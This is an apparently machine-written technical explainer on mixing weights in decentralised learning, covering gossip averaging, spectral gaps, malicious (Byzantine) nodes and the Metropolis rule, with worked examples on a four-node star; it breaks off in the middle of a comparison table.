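# Doubly stochastic mixing weights in decentralised learning and why malicious participants make them hard to establish

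## Decentralised training by averaging with neighbours

Decentralised learning trains a machine-learning model on many machines at once without a central server. Each machine, or node, holds its own data and its own copy of the model. In each round, a node improves its copy slightly using its own data, sends the result to a few other nodes, and then replaces its copy with a weighted average of its own model and the ones it has received. Over many rounds, the copies converge to nearly the same model, which draws on every node's data. The weights determine how much each node's data counts in that model. Doubly stochastic weights make every node count equally. Simple local rules produce these weights if all nodes report truthfully, but malicious nodes have no reason to do so.

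In more familiar arrangements, such as federated learning, every participant sends its update to a central server, which averages the updates and sends the result back. Information spreads quickly, but the server can become a bottleneck and its failure stops everything, as *Stability and Generalization for Decentralized Markov SGD* (2026) points out. In *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found that the busiest machine's traffic is proportional to the total number of nodes when there is a server, but grows only with that machine's number of neighbours when there isn't. In their experiments on up to 112 GPUs, the decentralised method ran up to ten times faster than well-tuned centralised ones when bandwidth was low or delays were long.

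Researchers now use the method to pretrain language models, though still at modest scale. Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026), in *SPICE*, trained a 134-million-parameter model on 32 replicas that exchanged selected parameter values with a few changing partners, and reached a lower error on held-out text than the other decentralised methods they tested. Training over the internet in general has lagged training in data centres by about a thousandfold in compute, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*. The word "decentralised" also covers systems that work differently. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* describes Covenant-72B, a language model that about 20 participants trained over the internet. Each round, a validator scored the contributions and picked which ones entered a single global aggregate, so no participant averaged with neighbours.

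### The network and one round of training

A graph is a set of nodes with links between some of the pairs. Here, a link means that two nodes can send each other messages. Two linked nodes are neighbours, and the degree of node i, written d_i, is its number of neighbours. A graph is connected if a path of links joins every pair of nodes.

The running example is a star of four nodes. Node 1 is at the centre and has a link to each of the three leaves, nodes 2, 3 and 4. The leaves have no links to each other, so the centre has degree 3 and each leaf has degree 1.

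The standard training algorithm is decentralised stochastic gradient descent. Write x_i for the model at node i, which is simply a long list of numbers. A round begins with a local step. Node i draws a small random batch of its own data and computes the gradient g_i, the direction in which the model's error on that batch rises fastest. It then moves a short distance the other way, replacing x_i with x_i − η g_i, where η is the step size. Next it sends the new x_i to all its neighbours and receives theirs. Finally it averages:

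x_i(new) = Σ_j W_ij x_j

The sum runs over node i itself and its neighbours, and W_ij is the weight that node i gives to the model from node j. This last step on its own, without any training, has the name gossip averaging. For the centre of the star it reads

x_1(new) = W_11 x_1 + W_12 x_2 + W_13 x_3 + W_14 x_4

while leaf 2 computes only W_21 x_1 + W_22 x_2. Whatever leaf 3 has learned reaches leaf 2 through the centre, one round late.

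The goal is a model x with a small average error over the nodes, (1/n) Σ_i f_i(x), where f_i(x) is the model's error on node i's data. No node can compute this average because each sees only its own data. Gossip compensates by spreading the effect of every local step through the network. A node may also average first and apply its gradient afterwards, which lets it compute and communicate at the same time, as Lian and colleagues note.

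### Three kinds of weight matrix

The weights W_ij form the mixing matrix W, which has one row and one column per node. Row i holds the weights that node i gives to models, and column j holds the weights that node j's model receives from all nodes, including itself. An entry is zero when two different nodes have no link. *Optimizing Stochastic Gradient Push under Broadcast Communications* (2026) observes that the matrix therefore controls how much the nodes communicate as well as how fast they train.

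All the weights are non-negative. W is row-stochastic if every row sums to one, column-stochastic if every column does, and doubly stochastic if both conditions hold. The table shows one example of each for three nodes in a line, with node 2 in the middle.

| | Row-stochastic | Column-stochastic | Doubly stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/3, 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| Row 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
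| Row 3 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/3, 1/2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| Row sums | 1, 1, 1 | 5/6, 4/3, 5/6 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Column sums | 5/6, 4/3, 5/6 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

In the row-stochastic example, each node takes the plain mean of its own model and its neighbours' models. Each row sums to one, but the middle node's column sums to 4/3 and the end nodes' columns to 5/6. In the column-stochastic example, each node instead splits its own value into equal shares and distributes them. This preserves the total, but the shares a node receives may add up to more or less than one.

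A node can satisfy the row condition alone, since it picks every weight in its row. The column condition depends on weights that other nodes pick, and it makes the value the nodes finally agree on the plain average of their starting values. The usual way to satisfy both is to make W symmetric, with W_ij = W_ji for every pair of nodes. Each column then equals the matching row, so if the rows sum to one, the columns do too. *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates* (Koloskova, Loizou and colleagues, 2020) includes symmetry in its definition of a mixing matrix, as does most of the field. Neighbours then have to agree on one weight per link, which they can work out from their degrees.

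Symmetric weights need links that carry messages both ways. If some links run only one way, a node may know only how many nodes it receives from, or only how many it sends to. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Row-Stochastic Matrices Can Provably Outperform Doubly Stochastic Matrices in Decentralized Learning* that nodes can then build only row-stochastic or only column-stochastic weights, which bias the result unless the algorithm corrects for it.

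Readers should check how each paper defines its matrix, because conventions differ. In work on "diffusion" strategies, such as *Stability and Performance Limits of Adaptive Primal-Dual Networks* (2014), the entry a_ℓk is the weight that node k gives to node ℓ. This is the transpose of the convention here, so the weights a node gives form a column, and a matrix whose columns sum to one ("left-stochastic") corresponds to a row-stochastic W. *Exact Diffusion for Distributed Optimization and Learning* (2017) warns in a footnote that related diffusion papers use the same symbol with the opposite direction.

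*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) uses W for the graph Laplacian rather than a mixing matrix. The Laplacian has the negated link weights off the diagonal and each node's total link weight on it, so its rows sum to zero. A node updates by subtracting a multiple of W times the current models. If L is the Laplacian and η now stands for a small enough communication step, the corresponding mixing matrix is I − ηL, where I is the identity matrix. This mixing matrix is symmetric and doubly stochastic.

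### How fast the copies come together

Suppose the three nodes in the line hold the numbers 0, 3 and 6 and average with the doubly stochastic weights from the table. Node 1 moves to 2/3 · 0 + 1/3 · 3 = 1, node 2 stays at 3, and node 3 moves to 5. Each round shrinks every node's distance from the average, 3, to two thirds of what it was, so after ten rounds all three nodes are within 0.06 of the average.

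The spectral gap, γ, measures this speed. It comes from the eigenvalues of W, the factors by which one round of averaging stretches or shrinks certain patterns of values across the network. A symmetric, doubly stochastic W always has the eigenvalue 1, which belongs to the pattern where all nodes agree and nothing changes. If λ_2 is the next largest eigenvalue in absolute value, then γ = 1 − |λ_2|. In the three-node example λ_2 is 2/3 and the gap is 1/3. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, state the standard guarantee for gossip without malicious nodes:

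Σ_i ‖x_i(t) − x̄‖² ≤ (1 − γ)^(2t) · Σ_i ‖x_i(0) − x̄‖²

Here t counts the rounds, x̄ is the average of the starting values and ‖·‖ is ordinary distance. Each round multiplies the overall distance to the average by at most 1 − γ. A gap γ of 1 means agreement after one round, while a gap of 0 means agreement is not guaranteed.

The gap depends heavily on the shape of the network. With the most common weights, Koloskova and colleagues report a mixing rate (a close relative of the gap) of 1 when every node is linked to every other, of order 1/n on a two-dimensional grid that wraps around at its edges, and of order 1/n² on a ring. On a ring of 10 nodes where each node gives weight 1/3 to itself and to each neighbour, the gap is about 0.13, and 17 rounds reduce the distance to a tenth. With 100 nodes, the gap is about 0.0013 and the same reduction can take some 1,750 rounds. One remedy is to pair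 nodes at random in each round, as in *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026). The expected mixing speed then no longer falls as the network grows.

The spectral gap is best read as a measure of how quickly averaging brings the nodes into agreement, which is only one factor in how well they learn. Cagnasso and colleagues cite earlier work in which the spectral gap did not predict training quality when all nodes had similar data. In *Unveiling the Power of Multiple Gossip Steps*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on a ring of 50 nodes with up to 20 averaging steps after each gradient step. More steps helped, with diminishing returns, but even with 20, the classifier performed clearly worse than one trained centrally.

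### What a malicious node can do

Everything above assumes that all nodes follow the protocol. Security research drops this assumption for some nodes and calls them Byzantine, a term from 1982 work by Leslie Lamport and colleagues on generals who must agree on a plan while traitors among them pass on conflicting messages. Below, "malicious" means the same as "Byzantine" and includes broken machines, since they may also send anything. The remaining nodes are honest. The goal of training becomes a model that does well on average over the honest nodes' data alone.

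Honest nodes do not know which of their neighbours are malicious. In the setting of *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), honest nodes also do not know how many of their neighbours are malicious, although malicious nodes make up less than half of the whole network. A malicious node may also send a different message on every link, so *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules* (Wu, Chen and Ling, 2022) labels each message with its receiver as well as its sender. In the star, a malicious centre could send one model to leaf 2 and its opposite to leaf 3, and the two leaves would have no link over which to compare what they received.

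*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) assumes that malicious nodes can collude and can see the data, the algorithm and the current model of every honest node. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) also assumes that the attacker knows the full layout of the network and that each malicious node knows all the others. Links between malicious nodes then make no difference to the analysis, because the nodes would learn nothing new through them. Few real attackers would know this much, but the assumption is deliberately pessimistic because a guarantee that holds against such an attacker also holds against one who knows less.

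In He and colleagues' model, the attacker cannot change the state of an honest node or tamper with messages between honest neighbours. To meet this condition in practice, *Giskard* (2026) uses a public-key infrastructure to authenticate the channel between each pair of nodes and an encryption protocol such as TLS to keep the contents private. It also assumes that honest messages arrive within a known delay. Requiring every node to sign its messages so that the whole network can verify them is more demanding. He and colleagues object that this needs a quadratic amount of communication and a unique identity for each node that all the others know. They also set aside Sybil attacks, in which one attacker registers many fake nodes, as a separate problem.

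A single malicious node is enough to make plain weighted averaging fail, as Wu and colleagues note, because honest neighbours include its bad message in their averages and pass the effects on.

No defence can work unless the honest nodes still form a connected network after the malicious nodes and all their links are removed. Otherwise, He and colleagues argue, some pair of honest nodes has no reliable way to exchange information, and training on all the honest data is impossible. Some earlier methods required the honest network to stay connected after losing as many further links as there are malicious nodes.

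Guaranteeing this condition in advance can require a lot of communication, because nobody knows where the malicious nodes will be. According to *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025), robust methods for sparse networks need a graph that is at least 2b-connected when b nodes are malicious, meaning that at least 2b nodes must be removed to disconnect it. With ten malicious nodes, every node would need at least 20 neighbours, which would add substantial communication to a large network that was kept sparse to limit it.

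The star falls far short of that standard. If one leaf is malicious, the centre and the other two leaves still form a connected line and can keep learning from one another. If the centre is malicious, each leaf is cut off from every other honest node, and no choice of weights can fix this.

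## Why the columns of the weight matrix must sum to one

When all nodes are honest, gossip averaging brings them to agreement if the rows of W sum to one, and the agreed value is the plain average of the starting values if the columns also sum to one. Training needs both conditions because the nodes must end up with the same model, and that model must be the one with the smallest average error over all nodes. *A general framework for decentralized optimization with first-order methods* (Xin, Pu and colleagues, 2020) calls these two requirements agreement and optimality.

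### Rows that sum to one bring agreement

If a node's weights are non-negative and sum to one, its new value lies between the smallest and largest of the values it averages. The highest value in the network can therefore never rise, and the lowest can never fall. Once all nodes hold the same value, averaging leaves it unchanged. In symbols, W1 = 1, where 1 is a column of n ones.

Agreement also requires that values actually spread. If every node gives all its weight to itself, the rows sum to one but no node ever moves. If two nodes give all their weight to each other, they swap values forever. Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis, in *Convergence Speed in Distributed Consensus and Averaging*, exclude both cases by assuming that each node keeps some weight for itself and that a chain of positive weights leads from every node to every other. The matrix W^t, which does the work of t rounds at once, then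 approaches a matrix whose rows all equal the same list p_1, ..., p_n. Every node ends up with the same mixture of the starting values:

p_1 x_1(0) + p_2 x_2(0) + ... + p_n x_n(0)

The numbers p_i are the stationary weights. They are positive and sum to one, and p_i is the weight that node i's starting value has in the final value.

### Columns that sum to one preserve the average

The sum of column j is the total weight with which node j's value enters the next round. The column condition says that this total is one for every node. In matrix form it reads 1^T W = 1^T, where 1^T is a row of ones. Multiplying x by 1^T adds up its entries, so one round of averaging gives

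1^T x(new) = 1^T W x

1^T W x = 1^T x

The round doesn't change the sum of all values, so it doesn't change their average either. Since the nodes also come to agree, the value they agree on must be the average of their starting values.

Xiao and Boyd (2004), in *Fast linear iterations for distributed averaging*, suggest thinking of each value as an amount of some resource, which averaging spreads evenly over the network. They also prove the converse, that if the nodes use the same matrix in every round and reach the plain average from any starting values, every row and every column of that matrix must sum to one.

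When only the rows sum to one, a different quantity stays constant. The stationary weights satisfy p^T W = p^T, so

p^T x(new) = p^T W x = p^T x

Because p^T W = p^T, the weighted average Σ_i p_i x_i stays constant. Once the nodes agree on some value c, their weighted average is also c, because the stationary weights sum to one. So c must equal the weighted average of the starting values. If every p_i is 1/n, the equation p^T W = p^T says that each column of W sums to one. Therefore, for a fixed W that brings agreement, the starting values count equally exactly when the columns of W sum to one.

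If the columns sum to one but the rows do not, averaging fails in another way. With the earlier column-stochastic weights for three nodes in a line and starting values of 0, 3 and 6, the nodes settle at about 2.57, 3.86 and 2.57. Their total stays at 9, so their average is still 3, but no node holds that value.

### Equal weights on a star

The most obvious rule is the plain mean from the earlier row-stochastic example, in which a node gives itself and each neighbour the weight 1/(d_i + 1). On the star of four nodes, the centre gives 1/4 to everyone and each leaf gives 1/2 to itself and 1/2 to the centre:

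| | Centre | Leaf 2 | Leaf 3 | Leaf 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Leaf 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaf 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Leaf 4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Column sum | 7/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Every row sums to one, but the centre's column sums to 7/4 because three leaves each give it half their weight.

Under this rule p_i is proportional to d_i + 1, as Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis show. To check this, let S be the sum of d_i + 1 over all nodes and set p_i = (d_i + 1)/S. Node i gives each value it uses the weight 1/(d_i + 1), so the product p_i W_ij is 1/S whenever j is node i or one of its neighbours. Column j has d_j + 1 such entries, which sum to (d_j + 1)/S = p_j, as p^T W = p^T requires. For the star, the values of d_i + 1 are 4, 2, 2 and 2, so S is 10 and the shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2.

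Now let the centre start at 10 and the leaves at 0. The plain average is 2.5, but the nodes approach 0.4 · 10 = 4:

| Round | Centre | Each leaf | Plain average | Average weighted by p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 4.375 | 4 |
| 2 | 4.375 | 3.75 | 3.906 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.906 | 4.063 | 4.023 | 4 |

Most of the error arises in the first round, when each of the three leaves adds half of the centre's value to its own new value and the centre keeps a quarter of it. If one leaf had started at 10 and every other node at 0, the nodes would have agreed on 2, which is below the true average of 2.5.

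The imbalance grows with the number of leaves in the star. A centre with 100 leaves has a share of 101/301, or about 34%, where an equal share would be about 1%. On a ring, all nodes have the same degree, so the same rule gives equal shares.

### What uneven shares do to training

In training, each node takes a gradient step before it averages. If g collects the gradients g_i of all nodes, a full round reads x(new) = W(x − ηg). Multiplying by p^T gives

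Σ_i p_i x_i(new) = Σ_i p_i x_i − η Σ_i p_i g_i

If all shares are 1/n, the average model moves against the average gradient. This is almost ordinary gradient descent on the intended objective, (1/n) Σ_i f_i(x), except that each node computes its gradient at its own model instead of at the average model. This difference matters less as the models become more similar. By the same argument, other shares p_i lead to the minimum of Σ_i p_i f_i(x), which counts some nodes' errors more than others'. Xi, Wu and Khan (2015) derive both results for convex functions in *On the Distributed Optimization over Directed Networks*. They also show that if only the columns sum to one, the average model still moves towards the minimum of the intended objective, but the individual nodes do not reach it because their models never agree.

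Wu and colleagues work through an example that makes the bias exact. They assume an ideal defence, which removes every trace of the malicious messages and leaves each honest node with an exact weighted average of honest models. Any remaining error must then come from the weights. The error of honest node i is

f_i(x) = ½ ‖x − z_i‖²

where z_i is the model that would suit node i's own data best. The average error over the honest nodes is smallest at the plain average of the z_i.

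The gradient of f_i at x_i is x_i − z_i, so the local step takes node i to x_i − η(x_i − z_i), or (1 − η)x_i + ηz_i. In other words, each node moves a fraction η of the way towards its own best model. Stacking the models into X and the targets into Z, and then averaging, gives

X(new) = (1 − η) W X + η W Z

Multiplying by p^T removes W, because p^T W = p^T. With y for the weighted average of the models, Σ_i p_i x_i, what remains is

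y(new) = (1 − η) y + η Σ_i p_i z_i

Each round multiplies the distance between y and Σ_i p_i z_i by 1 − η, so training ends near this weighted average of the targets. It equals the plain average for every choice of targets only if every share p_i is 1/n. A defence can therefore block everything the malicious nodes send and still train the wrong model if it leaves the honest nodes with uneven weights.

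Suppose all four nodes on the star with equal-neighbour weights are honest, the centre's best model is 10 and each leaf's is 0. Training approaches 4 instead of the intended answer, 2.5. Moving from 2.5 to 4 lowers the centre's error from about 28.1 to 18 but raises each leaf's from about 3.1 to 8, so the average error rises from about 9.4 to 10.5.

The result at 4 is still a reasonable compromise between the nodes, but not the intended one. *On the Learning Behavior of Adaptive Networks* (2013) describes such points as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other model lowers one node's error without raising another's. The shares p determine which point on this trade-off curve the nodes reach, and under the equal-neighbour rule, the shape of the network determines p.

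A smaller step size does not remove this bias, but it does reduce another error that occurs even with doubly stochastic weights. As Xin and colleagues explain, the best shared model is usually not the best model for any single node, so each node's gradient keeps pulling it away from the shared model. With a constant step size, the nodes stop at a distance from the target that is roughly proportional to the step size. The star's centre settles at about 3.88 and the leaves at about 4.08 when η = 0.1, compared with about 3.99 and 4.01 when η = 0.01. The weighted average is 4 in both cases, and shrinking the step further only brings the nodes closer to 4.

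### When uneven shares matter

If every node has the same error function, Σ_i p_i f_i equals that function whatever the shares are. In the quadratic example, all the z_i are then equal, so their weighted average doesn't depend on the weights. The bias therefore depends on how much the nodes' data differ and on whether the nodes with unusual data have unusually large or small shares.

Experiments are consistent with this. Palmieri, Valerio and colleagues (2026), in *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning*, trained models with equal-neighbour averaging on several kinds of network, some where all nodes had similar degrees and others with a few highly connected hubs. When every node's data came from the same distribution, learning proceeded almost identically on all the networks. When the data differed between nodes, the network's size and connectivity affected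 how well nodes learned information that only some of them had.

In an earlier study by the same group, *Impact of network topology on the performance of Decentralized Federated Learning*, Palmieri, Boldrini and colleagues (2024) simulated networks of 100 nodes and placed some classes of data only on the nodes with the most neighbours or only on those with the fewest. Knowledge held by well-connected nodes spread easily, while knowledge held by poorly connected nodes became diluted and spread better when the network had fewer links. Links carry information, but under averaging each extra neighbour also reduces the weight of the others. Stationary weights probably explain only part of the result, since a node's position also affects how quickly its model reaches the rest of the network.

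Uneven shares do some harm even when the nodes have similar data. Each gradient is noisy because it comes from a small random batch, and averaging over many nodes cancels much of the noise. In the analysis by Liu and colleagues, the remaining noise is proportional to the sum of the squared shares, which is 1/n when all shares are equal and larger otherwise. For the star of four nodes, the sum is 0.28 instead of 0.25, which hardly matters. For the star with 100 leaves, it is about 0.117, so 101 nodes reduce the noise only about as much as eight or nine equally weighted nodes would.

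### Symmetry, double stochasticity and equal weight

Papers often conflate three conditions: that W is symmetric, that it is doubly stochastic, and that all nodes have equal weight. If the rows sum to one, symmetry makes W doubly stochastic, but W can also be doubly stochastic without being symmetric.

If the rows of a matrix sum to one, its columns also sum to one only when the total weight each node gives to others equals the total weight others give to it. The star with equal-neighbour weights fails this condition because the centre gives 3/4 and receives 3/2, while each leaf gives 1/2 and receives 1/4. Symmetric weights balance every link separately, but a node's totals can also match when its individual links are uneven. For example, if three nodes form a circle in which node 1 averages equally with node 2, node 2 with node 3, and node 3 with node 1, each node gives 1/2 and receives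 1/2, even though every link has weight 1/2 in one direction and 0 in the other.

One-peer exponential graphs use this idea. The nodes are arranged in a circle, and in each round every node averages its value equally with that of a node further ahead. The distance between them starts at one place and doubles each round. *On graphs with finite-time consensus and their use in gradient tracking* (2023) describes the matrices as asymmetric and doubly stochastic, and notes that the links used in a single round may not connect the whole network. *Exponential Graph is Provably Efficient for Decentralized Deep Training* (2021) proves that if the number of nodes is a power of two, one pass through all the distances gives every node the exact average. For example, four nodes that start at 10, 0, 0 and 0 move to 5, 0, 0 and 5 in the first round, and all reach 2.5 in the second.

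Balance is also possible on many networks with one-way links. *Distributed strategies for generating weight-balanced and doubly stochastic digraphs* (2009) notes that balanced positive weights exist whenever directed paths lead from every node to every other. Scaling these weights down and letting each node keep the remainder makes the matrix doubly stochastic. The weights are hard to find without a central planner because each node's total outgoing weight must match the total incoming weight, which other nodes set.

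Symmetry remains the usual choice partly because it simplifies the mathematics. Xiao and Boyd require it when they search for the weights that average fastest, which turns a very hard optimisation problem into one that computers can solve efficiently. Requiring symmetry seems to slow averaging only a little. On a random network of 50 nodes and 200 links, they also searched for the weights that shrink the error most per round without requiring symmetry, and the solution they found was still symmetric.

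"Equal weight" is the most ambiguous of the three conditions. It can mean that a node gives the same weight to all the values it receives, as in the equal-neighbour rule, or that all nodes have the same share in the final result. In the star, each node weights the values it receives equally, but the nodes' shares in the final result differ. With the doubly stochastic weights for three nodes in a line, each end node gives itself 2/3 and its neighbour 1/3, but all three nodes have a share of 1/3.

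Giving nodes equal shares also means that a node with 100 examples counts as much as one with 10,000, which may not be what the participants want. Liu and colleagues compare two ways of training with intentionally unequal shares. In the first, each node multiplies its error function by its intended weight, and the mixing stays doubly stochastic. In the second, the nodes leave their error functions unchanged and use a row-stochastic matrix whose stationary weights are the intended shares, which a weighted version of the Metropolis rule produces. Both methods have the same objective, but the second can converge faster even when its matrix has a smaller spectral gap. This advantage is most likely when the nodes with larger intended shares also have proportionally more neighbours.

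## How the Metropolis rule sets weights from degrees

The Metropolis rule makes W doubly stochastic at the cost of one extra number per neighbour. Xiao, Boyd and Lall, in *Distributed Average Consensus with Time-Varying Metropolis Weights*, describe it as two exchanges of messages:

1. Each node contacts its neighbours and counts them. The count is its degree, d_i.
2. Each node sends its degree to all its neighbours and receives theirs.

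Node i then gives each neighbour j the weight

W_ij = 1/(max(d_i, d_j) + 1)

and keeps whatever remains, so W_ii is one minus the sum of the weights it gives to its neighbours. It never needs to know how many nodes the network has or how the links run beyond its own neighbourhood. The exchange costs one whole number per link in each direction, which is negligible next to a model with millions of parameters.

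The proof that these weights are doubly stochastic uses the symmetry of W. Node i gives its link to node j the weight 1/(max(d_i, d_j) + 1), and node j gives the same link the weight 1/(max(d_j, d_i) + 1). These weights are equal, so W is symmetric.

Because max(d_i, d_j) is at least d_i, node i assigns each neighbour a weight of at most 1/(d_i + 1). Its d_i neighbours together receive at most d_i/(d_i + 1), which leaves a self-weight of at least 1/(d_i + 1). All the weights are therefore non-negative.

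Finally, each row sums to one because the node keeps the remainder, and by symmetry each column does too.

Every link and every node's own value also has a positive weight, so on a connected network the nodes agree on the plain average.

### The rule on the star

On the star of four nodes, every link joins the centre, with degree 3, to a leaf, with degree 1. Every link therefore has weight 1/4:

| | Centre | Leaf 2 | Leaf 3 | Leaf 4 |
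|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Leaf 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaf 3 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Leaf 4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Column sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the centre starts at 10 and the leaves at 0, all four nodes reach the true average, 2.5, after a single round. Under the equal-neighbour rule they approached 4. The single round is a lucky result of this starting point. If leaf 2 starts at 10 and everyone else at 0, the nodes need longer:

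| Round | Centre | Leaf 2 | Leaves 3 and 4 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 0.63 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 5.31 | 1.09 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.88 | 2.31 | 2.5 |

Each round with Metropolis weights shrinks the differences between leaves to three quarters of their previous size, so the spectral gap is 1/4. The equal-neighbour rule halves the differences each round but converges to the wrong value. With 100 leaves, reducing the differences to a tenth takes about 230 rounds under Metropolis weights and four under equal-neighbour weights.

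Any doubly stochastic matrix would be slow here. The centre's column must sum to one, so the 100 leaves can give the centre a weight of at most 1/100 each on average. The Metropolis rule gives 1/101, almost the maximum. A leaf can learn about the other leaves only through the centre, so it has to learn slowly to keep the centre's own data from counting too much.

### From random sampling to averaging

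The rule descends from a method for drawing random samples. In 1953, Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues published a version for problems in statistical mechanics, which Hastings (1970), in *Monte Carlo sampling methods using Markov chains and their applications*, generalised. The aim is to design a random walk that spends a chosen share π_i of its time in each state i. It is enough that the walk moves between any two states equally often in both directions. If P_ij is the probability of moving from i to j, this means

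π_i P_ij = π_j P_ji

To give the walk the stationary distribution π, the walker at i proposes a move to j with probability q_ij. It accepts with probability min(1, π_j q_ji/(π_i q_ij)) and otherwise stays at i.

Hastings does not discuss networks, but his method can be applied to a random walk on one. At node i, the walker chooses evenly among that node and its d_i neighbours, so q_ij = 1/(d_i + 1). To spend equal time at every node, it accepts a move from i to j with probability min(1, (d_i + 1)/(d_j + 1)). Multiplying the two probabilities gives the Metropolis weight, 1/(max(d_i, d_j) + 1). The 1953 method required q_ij and q_ji to be equal, which fails when neighbours have different degrees, so the network rule depends on Hastings's generalisation.

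This origin explains two features of the weights. Nodes don't need to know how many nodes there are, because the calculation uses only the ratio of π_j to π_i, which is one when all shares are equal. The large weight that a leaf keeps for itself corresponds to refused moves. On the four-node star, a walker on a leaf proposes moving to the centre half the time and refuses half of those moves, so it stays put with probability 3/4. Hastings advises against high rejection rates in sampling, and on a network they slow the averaging in the same way.

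Xiao and Boyd brought the idea to distributed averaging in 2004 with the slightly larger weight 1/max(d_i, d_j), which they call the local-degree weight. It corresponds to a walker that never proposes its current node. If two nodes are linked only to each other, that link has weight 1, so each node gives its own value no weight and the two swap values forever. A ring with an even number of nodes can also oscillate. Xiao and Boyd therefore guarantee convergence only if the graph is not bipartite, meaning that its nodes cannot be split into two groups with links only between the groups. Xiao and colleagues add 1 to the denominator, which removes this exception because every node then gives its own value a weight of at least 1/n.

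Xiao and colleagues also wanted weights for networks whose links appear and disappear. If the nodes recompute the Metropolis weights every round, each round's matrix preserves the average, so the average never changes. The researchers prove that all nodes converge to the true average if the links that keep recurring together form a connected graph, even if the network is not connected in any single round. The theorem does not guarantee any particular speed, since the useful links may appear ever more rarely. A steady rate of convergence needs a further condition, such as a fixed number of rounds within which the links always connect the whole network. The equal-neighbour rule has no comparable guarantee, because its final value depends on which links were active and when.

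*Networked Agents in the Dark* (Varela, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) also uses the Metropolis rule with changing links, but in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards. Each agent sees only part of its surroundings and receives its own reward. Between episodes, the agents use a randomly drawn set of links to average their estimates of the team's future reward, so that each can learn to act for the team.

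### Other symmetric weights and what nodes must know

The simplest alternative puts the same weight α on every link and leaves node i with a self-weight of 1 − d_i α. The matrix is I − αL, where L is the Laplacian with all links weighted equally. He and colleagues describe α = 1/(d_max + 1), where d_max is the largest degree in the network. Every self-weight is then at least 1/(d_max + 1), so the matrix is doubly stochastic by the same argument as before. Nodes no longer need one another's degrees, but all must know d_max or agree on an upper bound for it. He and colleagues suggest that hardware limits may provide this bound, since a Bluetooth device can connect to only so many others.

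On the star, this rule gives the same weights as Metropolis, because every link touches the best-connected node. In other networks, its weights can be much smaller. If a hub has 100 neighbours, the fixed rule puts 1/101 on every link, including links between nodes with only two neighbours each. Metropolis also puts 1/101 on the hub's links, but it puts 1/3 on the links between two-neighbour nodes.

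A larger α can be faster, but choosing it well requires knowing the whole graph. Xiao and Boyd show that averaging converges if α lies between 0 and 2/μ_max, where μ_max is the largest eigenvalue of L. They also show that it converges fastest when α is 2/(μ_max + μ_2), where μ_2 is the smallest eigenvalue above zero. For the four-node star, μ_max is 4 and μ_2 is 1, so the best α is 0.4. The distance to the average then shrinks to 0.6 of its size each round instead of 0.75.

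With this α, however, the centre must give itself the weight 1 − 3 · 0.4 = −0.2. The rows and columns still sum to one, so mixing preserves the average, but the negative weight means the matrix is no longer doubly stochastic. A node's new value can then fall outside the range of the values it combines. If the centre starts at 10 and the leaves at 0, the centre moves to −2 and the leaves to 4. In the fastest symmetric weights that Xiao and Boyd found for a network of eight nodes, the two middle nodes also gave negative weights to themselves and to each other.

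The Laplacian form of gossip used by Gaucher and colleagues also requires global knowledge, because if all links have weight 1, the communication step must be no larger than 1/μ_max. They note that nodes can avoid this by using I − B as the Laplacian, where B is a doubly stochastic matrix such as the Metropolis matrix. The eigenvalues of I − B never exceed 2, so a step of 1/2 is safe on any network. The resulting mixing matrix is ½I + ½B, so each node's new value is half its old value plus half the weighted average given by B.

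Researchers call this kind of averaging lazy. The lazy Metropolis weights in *Linear Time Average Consensus on Fixed Graphs and Implications for Decentralized Optimization* (Olshevsky, 2014) omit the extra 1, so the weight on a link is 1/(2 max(d_i, d_j)). Every node keeps at least half of its own value, so the matrix has no negative eigenvalues and the nodes can't end up swapping values back and forth.

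| Rule | Weight on a link | What a node must know | Spectral gap on the four-node star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis | 1/(max(d_i, d_j) + 1) | Its own and its neighbours' degrees | 0.25 |
| Fixed | 1/(d_max + 1) | Its own degree and the largest degree in the network | 0.25 |
| Best constant Laplacian weight | 2/(μ_max + μ_2) | Its own degree and two eigenvalues of the whole network | 0.40 |
| Lazy Metropolis | 1/(2 max(d_i, d_j)) | Its own and its neighbours' degrees | 0.17 |

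### How many rounds the rules need

Xiao and Boyd compared several rules on two networks, using the versions without the extra 1. The table gives the number of rounds each rule needs, in the long run, to reduce the error by a factor of e (about 2.7).

| Network | Fixed, 1/d_max | Local-degree, 1/max(d_i, d_j) | Best constant weight | Best symmetric weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 nodes, 17 links | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
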